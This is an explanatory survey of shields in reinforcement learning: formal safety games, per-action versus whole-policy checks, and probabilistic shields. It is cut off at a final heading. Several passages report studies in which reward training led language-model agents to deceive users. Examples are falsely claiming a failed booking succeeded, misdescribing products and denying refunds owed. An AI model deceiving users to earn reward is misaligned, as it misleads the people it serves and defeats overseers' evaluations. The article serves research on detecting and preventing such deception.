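# Shielding Reinforcement Learning Against Deceptive Policies

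## Reinforcement learning, policies and shields

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to behave by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a reward after each action (a number measuring how well it did), and changes its behaviour to earn more reward. The game-playing program AlphaGo learned this way, and developers now use the same method to train language models. A long-standing weakness of the method is that the agent learns whatever behaviour earns reward, whether or not its developers want that behaviour.

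One remedy is a shield, a checker outside the learner that blocks or replaces behaviour that breaks a stated requirement. Most shields guard against physical mishaps, such as a robot driving off a ledge or a water tank running dry. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) instead use a shield to keep an agent from adopting a policy that would mislead another agent.

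### The learning loop

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, meaning the present facts that affect what can happen next, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and returns a reward, which is negative if the step went badly. For an assistant that books flights by chat, the state is the conversation so far and whatever the airline's system has returned. The actions are messages to the customer and calls to the booking tool, and the reward is the customer's thumbs up or thumbs down.

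The usual formal model of this loop is the Markov decision process. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a tuple (S, s₀, A, P, R). S is a finite set of states, s₀ is the state in which every run begins, and A is a finite set of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

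A policy specifies which action an agent takes, or the probability of each action, in every state it can encounter. The notation π(a | s) means the probability of taking action a in state s. Because a policy also covers states that rarely arise, someone watching the agent for a few hours sees only part of it.

Policies compete on their return, the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

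G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps after the first counts for about 0.35. The environment and often the policy involve chance, so one policy can produce many different returns. The learner looks for the policy with the highest average return, called the expected return.

The agent starts without access to P or R. It has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, then repeat the ones that earned reward. Exploration lets it find solutions that no programmer thought of, but can also cause damage during training, because an agent with no other source of information has to go over a ledge to learn that it is dangerous.

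### How reward can teach deception

This loop includes no separate measure of truth. If a false statement brings more reward than a true one, training favors the false statement as it would any other action that brings more reward.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the flight-booking case experimentally in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model, tried to make bookings for customers simulated by other language models, and the booking tool returned an error. The customers, who could not see the tool, tended to mark the assistant down when it reported the error and were pleased when it said the booking had gone through. Over repeated rounds of training on this feedback, the assistant stopped admitting the error. In some conversations it claimed success, and in others it acted as though it had never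 tried to book or hinted that the trip was a bad idea. The model had already been through ordinary safety training and behaved almost unobjectionably at the start, but harmful habits took hold within a few rounds across the four kinds of conversation studied. Because the customers were simulated, the experiment shows that such feedback can teach a model to lie, but not how often real customers would give it.

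Suppose that one booking in five fails, and that customers give 1 point when told a booking succeeded and 0 when told it failed. An honest policy earns 0.8 on average, and a policy that always reports success earns 1.0. Customers who knew the true outcomes would instead give 1 for a real booking, 0 for an honest report of failure, and −1 for a false report of success that leaves a traveller stranded at the airport. Under these scores, the honest policy still averages 0.8, but the dishonest one averages 0.6. Training uses only the first set of scores, so it favours the dishonest policy.

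Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, state the general result, which they take from earlier work by Lang and colleagues. Write J(π) for the true expected return of a policy, Ĵ(π) for the return according to an evaluator who sees only part of what happened, and Δ(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π) for the evaluator's error. Let π* be a policy that is truly best, and π′ a worse one that nevertheless comes out on top in the evaluator's scores. Then Ĵ(π′) ≥ Ĵ(π*). Replacing each Ĵ by J + Δ and rearranging gives

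Δ(π′) − Δ(π*) ≥ J(π*) − J(π′).

An inferior policy can win only if the evaluator's error favors it by at least as much as it loses in true value. In the booking example, the lying policy gains 0.4 from the error and loses 0.2 in true value, which is more than enough for it to win.

That argument concerns a deceived evaluator, but the deceived party need not be the one who gives the reward. A company may reward its assistant for keeping refunds low, and the assistant may do this by falsely telling customers that they have no right to a refund. The reward then accurately measures what the company asked for, so evaluating the company's results more accurately would not help the customers. In the games that Sahbane and colleagues study, one agent also gains from another's false belief, and its reward correctly records that gain.

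The evidence that commercial rewards have this effect is mixed. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, fine-tuned two small language models on the sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. This is a simpler procedure than full reinforcement learning, though the pressure is similar. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, also learned to predict the customers' stated reasons. It then beat its untrained self in just under 56% of head-to-head contests, while the share of its pitches that misdescribed the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. El and Zou's abstract reports this as a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which is right in relative terms and small in absolute ones. (The 6.3% gain in sales that the abstract sets beside it appears to belong to a different training run, in which misrepresentation rose by 5.7%.)

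*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a stricter test. It places a customer-service agent between a company and a customer with a documented claim, and counts a lie only if the model has first shown, by answering a neutral question, that it knows what the customer is due. Eighteen models were given a business incentive but no instruction to lie, and their rates of lying ranged from zero (GPT-5.5) to more than half of the cases (DeepSeek-V4-Pro). The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward for the outcome that the company preferred. It lied in 51% of cases before training and in 50% to 53% afterwards, depending on the training method, a change well within the noise.

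This null result is weak evidence. Only 10% of the untrained model's dialogues ended in the company's favour, so the reward had little to reinforce, and each online reinforcement learning run lasted only fifty steps. Reward teaches deception when deceiving earns more reward and the learner happens to try it while exploring, and a developer who has written only a reward function cannot rule out either condition.

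### What a shield judges, and when

The first choice in designing a shield is what it should evaluate. A per-action shield evaluates each action when the agent chooses it, based on the current state or the history so far. Alshiekh and colleagues compute theirs in advance from a formal safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment. They place it either before the agent, where it provides a list of permitted actions, or after the agent, where it lets safe actions through and replaces any other with a safe one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives the general definition of a shield as a function that takes the history and the agent's proposed choice and returns the choice that the environment receives. The policy is not an input, so the shield has access only to the path the agent has taken, not to the whole tree of things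 that might happen under the policy.

A whole-policy shield accepts or rejects a learner's complete policy, called the candidate, before the learner may adopt it. Sahbane and colleagues write that they shield "the whole policy rather than individual decisions". Their procedure starts from a reference policy already known to be safe and tests each candidate in every setting of the game, where a setting is one complete draw of the random facts at the start. If the candidate would deceive the other agent in any setting, the reference policy stays in place. A candidate that passes and is better than the reference becomes the new reference.

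The other choice is when the shield acts. A shield active during training limits what the agent can do while exploring, or what it can become. A shield active at run time can protect the people who deal with the finished system, even if it had no part in the training. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that their second kind of shield, placed after the agent, works on a policy that no longer changes. They recommend keeping a per-action shield on in both phases. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) offers a software library whose shields run in training or in deployment.

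Judging the whole policy at run time is the rarest combination. If a policy is frozen and its environment resembles the model used to check it, one check before release is enough, which leaves little for a whole-policy shield to do. The nearest example is a hybrid by Corsi and colleagues (2024), which Pranger and Könighofer mention among related work. It first verifies the whole trained neural network, then turns on a per-action shield only in the regions of the state space where verification found problems.

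| | Acts during training | Acts at run time |
|---|---|---|
| **Judges one action** | Pranger and Könighofer: a shield withholds risky moves near lava while an agent learns to cross a grid | Alshiekh and colleagues: a shield corrects the unsafe actions of an agent whose policy is already fixed |
| **Judges a whole policy** | Sahbane and colleagues: a shield rejects any candidate policy that would deceive another agent | Corsi and colleagues: verification of the whole network decides where a per-action shield switches on (a hybrid) |

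The 2023 deception shield thus belongs in the lower left cell: it judges whole policies, and it does so during training.

### Shield or penalty

Instead of adding a shield to the loop, designers often subtract from the reward whenever the agent misbehaves. An agent that maximises expected return will still misbehave if the expected gain exceeds the penalty, whereas a shield makes the misbehaviour unavailable.

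The penalty needed depends on how much reward the misbehaviour earns. In the booking example the lying policy collects 1.0 against 0.8, so the expected penalty has to exceed 0.2 per booking. Only one booking in five involves a lie, so the penalty must exceed 1 point per lie, or 2 points per detected lie if the monitor catches only half of them. Li and colleagues prove a general version for a system in which a monitor exposes deception and a perfect verifier, a program that checks the monitor's claims, turns them into penalties. Honest behaviour is then the only stable outcome if, for every deceptive policy π, the expected penalty is greater than Δ(π) − Δ(π*), the extra evaluation error from which that policy benefits. This condition is conservative. It requires a penalty of 0.4 in the booking example because it ignores the true value that the liar destroys. It is also hard to apply because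 it covers every deceptive policy, so the designer must set the penalty high enough for the most rewarding deception available, including deceptions that nobody has thought of yet.

Pranger and Könighofer's experiments show the difference between penalizing unsafe moves and blocking them. An agent had to cross a grid with slippery tiles beside a pool of lava. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for sliding into the lava, and on a slippery tile it slid north or south with probability 0.1. Agents trained with the penalty alone reached a respectable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Agents trained with the same penalty and a shield that blocked any move with more than a 1% risk of ending in lava (0.1% in a stricter version) rarely fell in and reached high reward sooner. The comparison covers only one penalty size. A heavier penalty might have kept the unshielded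 agents further from the lava, but they would still have had to fall in to learn from it.

Unlike the agents, the shield had a correct model of the grid and its slippery tiles. Shielding requires someone to specify in advance, precisely enough for a program to check, what to rule out and what leads to it. Penalties require less. Li and colleagues applied penalties to free-form conversation, where no exact model exists, by training a second language model to look for deception in the agent's record. In a role-playing test, they report 26% better mitigation than the strongest rival method.

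Alshiekh and colleagues also consider a shield that both replaces an unsafe action and penalizes the agent for proposing it, so that the agent can learn to avoid the action without anyone suffering the consequences. They note that the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training ends. A per-action shield can therefore leave the agent with a policy that would be dangerous without it. The shield of Sahbane and colleagues checks the policy itself, so the learner's final policy is one that has passed the check. The reward a candidate policy would have earned does not affect whether it passes.

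## How a per-action shield works

A per-action shield has to judge an action before its consequences appear. A car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, while nothing has yet gone wrong, so a checker that waits for a violation acts too late. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore compute in advance which situations still allow the system to avoid a violation. They combine the safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment into a game whose solution is the shield.

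The running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. A controller opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to keep the heater's energy use low. Energy use depends on the water level in a way the controller has to learn. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also hold each new position for at least three seconds.

### From a requirement to a game

The designer writes the requirement in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences of moments. To the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" it adds operators for time: X p means that p holds at the next moment, and G p means that p holds now and at every later moment. With one moment per second, the tank's requirement is

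G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

Under the second line, if a valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. The third line is the same rule for opening.

The method handles only safety requirements in the technical sense, which means that any violation happens after finitely many steps and nothing later can repair it. "The tank never overflows" is a safety requirement, but "the tank is full at some point" is not, because a tank that has not filled yet may still do so. An algorithm can therefore translate the formula into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads the run step by step and enters an error state when a violation occurs. For the tank, the automaton mostly tracks how recently the valve moved.

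The designer must also describe how water behaves. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second and a closed one lets in nothing, while between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out in either case. This description, called an abstraction, doesn't include probabilities, rewards or energy. It must be conservative, meaning that it allows everything the real tank can do, though it may also allow things that never happen. If the real valve could let in 3 litres per second, the abstraction would be wrong and the guarantee would fail. If it never let in more than 1.5, the guarantee would hold but the shield would be stricter than necessary.

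Combining the safety automaton and the abstraction produces a game in which each position pairs a state of one with a state of the other. In every round, an environment player picks the next observation, then a system player, who stands for the agent, picks an action. The system player loses if the game reaches the requirement's error state. Treating the environment as an opponent makes the shield hold in the worst case the abstraction allows. If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the game moves to a "paradise state" that counts as a win for the system player, since the shield only has to work where its model is right. The tank's game has 602 positions after Alshiekh and colleagues merge all error positions into one and all paradise positions into another.

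The solution of the game is its winning region W, the set of positions from which the system player can avoid the error state for ever. The standard algorithm works backwards. It starts with every position except the error state and deletes any position where some observation would leave the system player without an action that stays inside the remaining set. Each deletion can take away another position's last good action, so the algorithm repeats until nothing changes. The shield then follows directly. If g is the current position, l the latest observation and δ the rule that gives the next position, the allowed actions are

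λ(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}.

Suppose the tank's valve is closed and the level is 94. Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow. At 2 litres per second with no outflow, the level would reach 100, which violates the requirement. From 93 it would reach at most 99, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93. Closing the valve commits the controller to three seconds in which up to 3 litres may drain away. Closing at level 3 could therefore empty the tank, while closing at level 4 leaves at least 1 litre, so when the water is low the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. The thresholds 93 and 4 come from solving the game and do not appear in the requirement.

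### Preemptive and post-posed shields

Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield placed before the agent preemptive and one placed after it post-posed. A preemptive shield gives the agent the list of safe actions, λ(g, l), while a post-posed shield replaces any action that could lead out of W. In a variant of the post-posed shield that interferes less, the agent ranks several actions and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one, picking its own action only if none of them is safe.

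A preemptive shield requires a learning algorithm that can work with a changing list of actions. A post-posed shield works with any algorithm, but Pranger and Könighofer warn that its corrections can bias what the agent learns, because the agent proposes one action and experiences the result of another. Post-posed shields can also reduce performance after training. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that most of them intervene only when the agent is about to do something unsafe, and by then the only safe options may be poor ones.

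The learner also needs a reward for the action the shield replaced. Suppose the tank controller tries to open the valve at level 96 and the shield keeps it closed. Staying closed earns its usual reward, and the designer can assign the same reward to the attempt to open, instead of the penalty described earlier. The agent then has no reason to stop trying to open the valve at 96, and its best policy may propose many unsafe actions. These proposals do no harm as long as the shield corrects them, so here too the shield has to stay on after training.

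### What the proofs establish

Every action the shield allows leads from one position in W to another, whatever the environment does. By the definition of W, at least one such action exists for each possible observation, so the agent always has an action it can take. A run that starts in W therefore stays in W, where the requirement has not failed at any position unless the environment has already departed from the abstraction. This proof of correctness doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, so the guarantee holds from the start of training as well as afterwards.

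Alshiekh and colleagues also prove minimum interference, meaning that the shield blocks an action only when it has to. For any blocked action, they construct a second environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which every move the abstraction permits has positive probability. Since the environment player could force a violation after the blocked action, a violation in this second environment has positive probability whatever the agent does next. A shield based only on the abstraction cannot distinguish the second environment from the real one, so it must block the action. Interference is therefore minimal only relative to the abstraction. In the real tank, some water may always drain while the valve is open, which would make opening it at 94 harmless, but the shield would still block that action.

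Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) call the same idea maximal permissiveness in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*. A safety controller is maximally permissive if it allows every action that any other safety controller for the same requirement would allow. Every safety requirement that can be met has exactly one such controller. Liveness requirements, under which something good must eventually happen, generally have none. For example, two routes may each lead a robot to its goal, but a controller that permits both at every step also lets the robot switch between them forever without reaching it.

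The remaining question is whether learning still works. The shielded problem is itself a Markov decision process. Its states pair a state of the environment with a state of the shield, its actions are the allowed ones, and its probabilities come from the original environment. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes therefore converges here too, on two conditions:

- The learner must see the shield's state as well as the environment's. At level 50, a valve that moved one second ago and a valve that moved ten seconds ago allow different actions. A learner that saw only the level would find that the same action had different effects for no visible reason. If the requirement concerns only the present state and the abstraction can be read off the latest observation, the shield needs no memory and this condition disappears.
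- When none of the actions in a ranking is safe, a post-posed shield must pick the replacement according to fixed probabilities, since otherwise the environment would change as the agent learned.

The learner converges to the best policy that the shield allows. This policy may earn less reward than the best safe policy in the real environment, because a coarse model blocks some harmless actions.

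### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tested the method on a desktop computer in four domains, one of them with two versions.

| Domain | What the shield enforced | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid | No crashes, and no more than two consecutive steps on a bomb | 2 seconds | Only unshielded agents earned negative rewards, and shielded ones tended to learn faster |
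| 15×9 grid | No crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | The same, but only one kind of shielded agent found the best path |
| Car driving round a block | No crashes into walls | 2 seconds | The shielded car never crashed, and the unshielded one was still crashing at the end |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not early without having picked up a diver | Not reported | No violations and no change in performance |
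| Water tank | The requirement given above | Under 1 second | All agents found an optimal policy, and shielded ones found it much sooner |

In the 9×9 grid, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe moves never reached the top score, which suggests that raising the penalty can reduce performance even where it improves safety. In the 15×9 grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path. Agents that proposed a single action, or that lost reward when the shield corrected them, learned worse routes.

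These were easy conditions for a shield. The grid-world shields had exact models. In Seaquest, the agent learned from screen images, but the shield got its information directly from the game's simulator, including the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. The experiment therefore shows that a shield can protect an agent that learns from pixels when the shield itself has direct access to the simulator's data. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) addresses the harder case in which the program has to guess the state from what it perceives. Its shield works from a set of states the agent might be in, and the size of such a shield grows exponentially with the number of classes that the perception system distinguishes.

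### Removing the shield after training

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested whether an agent that trains behind a shield for long enough learns safe habits and no longer needs the shield. They used a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a snake through a network of corridors and tries to eat all the apples of its own colour first or to cut the other snake off.

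While the snake travels down a corridor, their shield estimates the probability of a collision within a limited number of steps for each exit from the next crossing, and blocks the exits that are too risky. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second in every measured case. In an earlier study of a similar task, computing a complete shield in advance for 10 steps ahead took about six hours. However, the shield does not account for dangers beyond the last step it considers, so the snake may arrive somewhere with no good exits left.

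During training, shielded agents earned more reward than unshielded ones. Könighofer and colleagues then had neural-network agents play 1,000 games with the shield off and 1,000 with it on. Some of these agents had trained with an "informed" shield, which also subtracted 100 from the reward for every action it blocked. The results below are for an agent whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent, which meant taking risks.

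| Shield during training | Wins in 1,000 games, shield off | Wins in 1,000 games, shield on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Blocks above 1% risk | 698 | 906 |
| Informed, blocks above 1% risk | 776 | 919 |
| Informed, blocks above 50% risk | 741 | 925 |

With the shield off, the agent trained without a shield played best. The agents use Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the shield silently blocks an action, that action never causes a crash, so nothing lowers its estimate. Once the shield is gone, the untested action may have the highest estimate. Penalizing blocked actions helped, but those agents still played worse than the unshielded agent. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because the penalty falls on an action that could lead to a crash some steps later, which is harder to learn from than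 the crash itself.

With the shield on, all four agents finished within 19 wins of one another, regardless of how they were trained. Each row of the table appears to come from a single trained agent, so small differences mean little, but the drop from 870 to 698 is too large to be explained by chance in the games played.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* says that a shield may be discarded once the agent has learned an optimal policy. This is right in principle, since an optimal policy for the shielded problem uses only allowed actions. But the agent learned to choose from a list of actions that the shield had already shortened, so to keep choosing from that list it needs either the shield or a copy of what the shield computed.

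### Tools in 2026

For years the practical obstacle to shielding was software, since formal-methods tools and reinforcement learning libraries did not fit together. Pranger and Könighofer's TempestPy closes much of that gap. For every state s and action a it computes a risk,

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · p(s′), summed over all possible next states s′,

where p(s′) is the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s′, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows every action whose risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky ones. Setting δ to 0 brings back the older rule, under which the agent may take only actions that leave a certain way out. A higher δ lets it take small chances, although capping the risk of each action does not cap the risk of a whole run.

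TempestPy comes with MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds that includes the lava crossing described earlier. In another of these worlds, an agent has to reach a goal while an adversary patrols the grid. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, loses 1 if the adversary catches it and loses 0.01 with every step. Pranger and Könighofer set δ to 0 and built the shield for an adversary that makes the worst possible moves, although the one in the grid followed a fixed route. In results averaged over five runs, the shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, and its reward stayed low.

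MiniGridSafe generates the shield's model from the same definition as the environment, so the two are guaranteed to match. Without a shared definition like this, someone has to build the model by hand. The software also stores every state of the model individually, which limits it to small problems.

### Doing without a ready-made model

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of their approach is that it needs a model, but argue that this is unavoidable wherever an action's safety depends on the state. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, object that building models takes expert labour and that the computation needed to solve the game grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the state and action spaces. In their alternative, the user lists unsafe actions in terms of features of the state, and the shield blocks them. They restrict their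 analysis to deterministic environments and assume that any unsafe action ends the episode with the lowest possible reward. The list need not be complete, because the agent can generalise from its own failures, but this means it has to experience some. The list also covers actions that lead to danger later only if the user has identified them in advance. For the water tank, the user would have to work out the number 93 by hand.

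Another option is to learn the model during training. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, record everything the agent does and observes, and use an algorithm to infer a finite automaton from the records. The algorithm merges situations that have led to similar results, so a crash in one place can make the shield block a similar action elsewhere. The program periodically rebuilds the shield from the latest automaton. To keep the shield from being overcautious early on, when there is little data, it allows any action the agent hasn't tried yet, and the algorithm merges two situations only after their results have matched over a long enough sequence of steps.

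A shield that allows untried actions cannot prevent first mistakes. Waga and colleagues prove that their shield guarantees safety once the learned automaton is a correct abstraction of the real system, which may take a long time. They tested it on seven tasks, training 30 agents per task and method, and in all seven it reduced the number of training episodes with unwanted behaviour compared with unshielded training. The reduction was about 77% in a car-racing game, but in a grid world with a second, randomly moving robot the count fell only from about 6,996 to 5,623. The trained grid-world agents were also slightly less safe, with 73% of test episodes free of unwanted behaviour against 80% without a shield, probably because the shield had mistakenly blocked some useful exploration. In a taxi game, the share of test episodes free of unwanted behaviour rose from 57% to 100% with the shield.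 Shielding added at most about two and a half hours of computing time.

More recent papers try to determine how far an agent can trust a learned model. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) bounds the average rate of safety costs in terms of the model's prediction error. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plans against a range of possible transition probabilities instead of a single estimate. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its estimates as data come in, and reports a trade-off between safety and exploration, because a strict shield blocks the exploratory actions that would improve the model. Learning the model makes shields usable in more settings, but it weakens the original guarantee, which held from the first step of training.

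### Requirements over states and actions

The designer must also be able to state the requirement in terms of the states and actions the shield can observe. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a shield can have memory, as the tank's does. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses memory to keep a robot from moving in loops, and shows how to verify that a safe action always exists. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) partly covers liveness requirements by blocking actions that could trap the agent in a cycle from which it never reaches one of its goals.

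The requirement may change while the system runs. Corsi and colleagues consider a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. They compute one small shield in advance for each possible obstacle. When obstacles come into view, the program keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields allow, then removes any state left without a safe action. Preparing the shields took a few minutes. Each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing the shield from scratch.

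Some forms of dishonesty fit this format too. For the flight-booking assistant, a designer could write G(error → ¬claim), which means the assistant never claims a successful booking while the tool's last answer is an error. The formula is simple, but a program has to decide which messages count as a claim. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the assistant sometimes hinted that the trip was a bad idea instead of claiming success, and the formula would have allowed those messages. A better set of labels might catch them, since the evidence is in the conversation. But the shield cannot learn from labels on a single conversation what the assistant would have said if the booking had gone differently.

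## Why some safety requirements concern the whole policy

What an agent would have done in other circumstances matters for safety as well as honesty. Many safety requirements allow some risk, such as "the agent reaches a bad state with probability at most 0.5". That probability depends on what the policy would do in every possible course of events, but a per-action shield has access only to the one that is occurring.

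The classical shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, which allows no risk, is both safe and maximally permissive. Heck and colleagues prove that when a requirement allows some risk, no shield can be both in some environments. In those environments, either some policies still break the requirement after the shield corrects them, or the shield interferes with some policies that already meet it.

### Two risks that are acceptable only separately

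In the paper's example, the agent reaches one of two states, s₁ or s₂, with probability 0.5 each. In both states it chooses between a safe action, which never leads to the bad state, and a risky action, which always does. The safety requirement caps the probability of reaching the bad state at 0.5.

| Action in s₁ | Action in s₂ | Probability of the bad state | Meets the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
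| Safe | Safe | 0 | Yes |
| Risky | Safe | 0.5 | Yes |
| Safe | Risky | 0.5 | Yes |
| Risky | Risky | 1 | No |

Suppose some shield is both safe and maximally permissive, and it is applied to the policy that takes the risky action in both states. When the agent reaches s₁ and proposes the risky action, the shield either replaces that action or allows it.

- If the shield replaces the action, it also replaces it for the policy that is risky in s₁ and safe in s₂. The two policies have the same history at s₁ and propose the same action, so the shield cannot tell them apart. But the second policy meets the requirement, so the shield is not maximally permissive.
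- If the shield lets the action through, it has to block the risky action in s₂, because otherwise the agent is certain to reach the bad state. At s₂, however, the agent looks exactly like one whose policy is safe in s₁ and risky in s₂. The shield therefore interferes with that policy too, although it meets the requirement.

Either way, the shield lacks one of the guarantees it was supposed to have. More memory would not help, because the histories contain nothing about the state that the run did not reach. This is true even though the histories in this proof include the probabilities with which the agent chose each action, which most shields do not receive.

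The result holds for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, because a random draw placed before the example can shift the threshold. For a threshold of 0.1, the draw can send 5% of runs straight to the bad state, 85% to a harmless end and the other 10% into the example. If r is the risk inside the example, the total risk is 0.05 + 0.1r, which is at most 0.1 exactly when r is at most 0.5.

The difficulty disappears when the threshold is 0. Any branch that can lead to the bad state then violates the requirement, whatever the policy does elsewhere. In the example, only the policy that is safe in both states meets the requirement. A shield that blocks both risky actions therefore enforces the requirement without interfering with any acceptable policy, which is why the classical shield can have both guarantees.

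### The mixing lemma

The example illustrates a general fact about shields. Heck and colleagues call a policy a mixture of a set of policies if every history it can produce, including the choices made along the way, is one that some policy in the set could also produce. They show in a lemma that a shield that leaves every policy in the set untouched must also leave the mixture untouched. If the shield changed the mixture's choice after some history, some policy in the set could have reached the same history and made the same choice, so the shield would have changed that policy too.

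In the example, the policy that is risky in both states is a mixture of the two that are each risky in only one. On runs through s₁, it looks like the policy that is risky only in s₁, and on runs through s₂, it looks like the policy that is risky only in s₂. A shield that allows both of these acceptable policies therefore also allows the unacceptable one.

Areas on a graph can show what share of the acceptable policies a safe shield must interfere with. Let x be the probability that a policy takes the risky action in s₁, and y the same for s₂. The policy's total risk is 0.5x + 0.5y, so it meets the requirement when x + y ≤ 1. On a graph with x and y as axes, the acceptable policies fill a triangle with an area of 0.5. By the mixing lemma, a shield that allows some value of x and some value of y must also allow the two together, so its allowed policies form a rectangle. The largest rectangle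 that fits inside the triangle lets x and y each go up to 0.5 and has an area of 0.25. By this measure, every safe shield interferes with at least half of the acceptable policies.

Heck and colleagues also prove a converse. If a set of policies contains all its own mixtures and always leaves the agent free to choose the safest actions, some shield allows exactly that set. We can therefore test a requirement by checking whether mixing acceptable policies can produce an unacceptable one. This can happen with deception, since whether a message misleads depends partly on what the policy would have said in other settings.

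### Capping the risk of each action

Before this theorem, the practical way to handle probabilistic requirements was the delta-shield, which limits how much risk a single action can add. Q(s, a) is the risk of action a in state s, computed as in TempestPy, and V(s) is the lowest such risk among the actions available in s. The original delta-shield blocks a when δ · Q(s, a) > V(s), for a fixed δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an allowed action can have at most twice the lowest risk available in that state. An additive version limits the difference between Q and V instead of their ratio.

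Like TempestPy's shield, neither version caps the risk of a whole run, because neither keeps a running total. The original version can also allow too much risk in a single decision. Suppose the threshold is 0.25, the agent's safest action carries a risk of 0.25, and another action carries a risk of 0.4. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the other action because half of 0.4 is less than 0.25, and nothing the agent does later can bring the risk back under the threshold. The shield can also be too strict. If the safest action carries no risk and the other carries a risk of exactly 0.25, every policy meets the requirement, yet the shield blocks the other action because any positive fraction of 0.25 is more than zero. Heck and colleagues construct environments with both kinds of failure for every threshold and every δ strictly between 0 and 1.

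### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield that does keep a running total still has to assume something about the branches that the run has missed. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible there. It adds up the risk the agent has taken beyond what was necessary:

risk taken = Σ Pr(hₖ) · [Q(sₖ, dₖ) − V(sₖ)]

Here hₖ is the history up to step k, Pr(hₖ) is its probability, and dₖ is the agent's choice in state sₖ. The shield allows choices as long as the total is at most the threshold minus V(s₀), the lowest risk achievable from the start. After that, it allows only the safest actions.

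The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible on the branches it missed. It adds up how much safer the agent has been than the most dangerous policy, and allows risky choices only when this total is large enough to guarantee that the threshold is met.

In an example from the same paper, an agent passes three points in a row, with a threshold of 0.2 on its total risk of reaching the bad state. At each of the first two points, it can decline to gamble or gamble with a risk of 0.1. At the third point, it faces a risk of 0.1 whatever it does. The total risk is 0.1 without gambling, 0.19 with one gamble and 0.271 with two, so the agent may gamble at most once.

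- The optimistic shield has a budget of 0.1. A gamble at the first point uses 0.09, and a second would bring the total to 0.171, so the shield allows the first gamble and blocks the second.
- The pessimistic shield requires the agent to have accumulated 0.071 of safety before it gambles. The agent starts with none, so the shield blocks a gamble at the first point. Declining there earns 0.081, which leaves the agent free to gamble at the second point.

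The optimistic shield works here because every run that avoids the bad state passes through the same points. In the example with s₁ and s₂, the shield has a budget of 0.5, and the risky action in either state uses all of it. No run visits both states, so the shield allows both risky actions and the total risk is 1. The pessimistic shield blocks both.

In general, the optimistic shield is maximally permissive but guarantees only weak safety, meaning that on any single run, the agent's choices so far fit some policy that meets the requirement. The pessimistic shield is safe, but its only guarantee about permissiveness is that it interferes only when the choices so far also fit some policy that breaks the requirement. Heck and colleagues compare the optimistic rule to treating a policy as "innocent until proven guilty", and the pessimistic rule to the reverse. At a threshold of 0, both shields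 become the classical shield.

### Saturated shields

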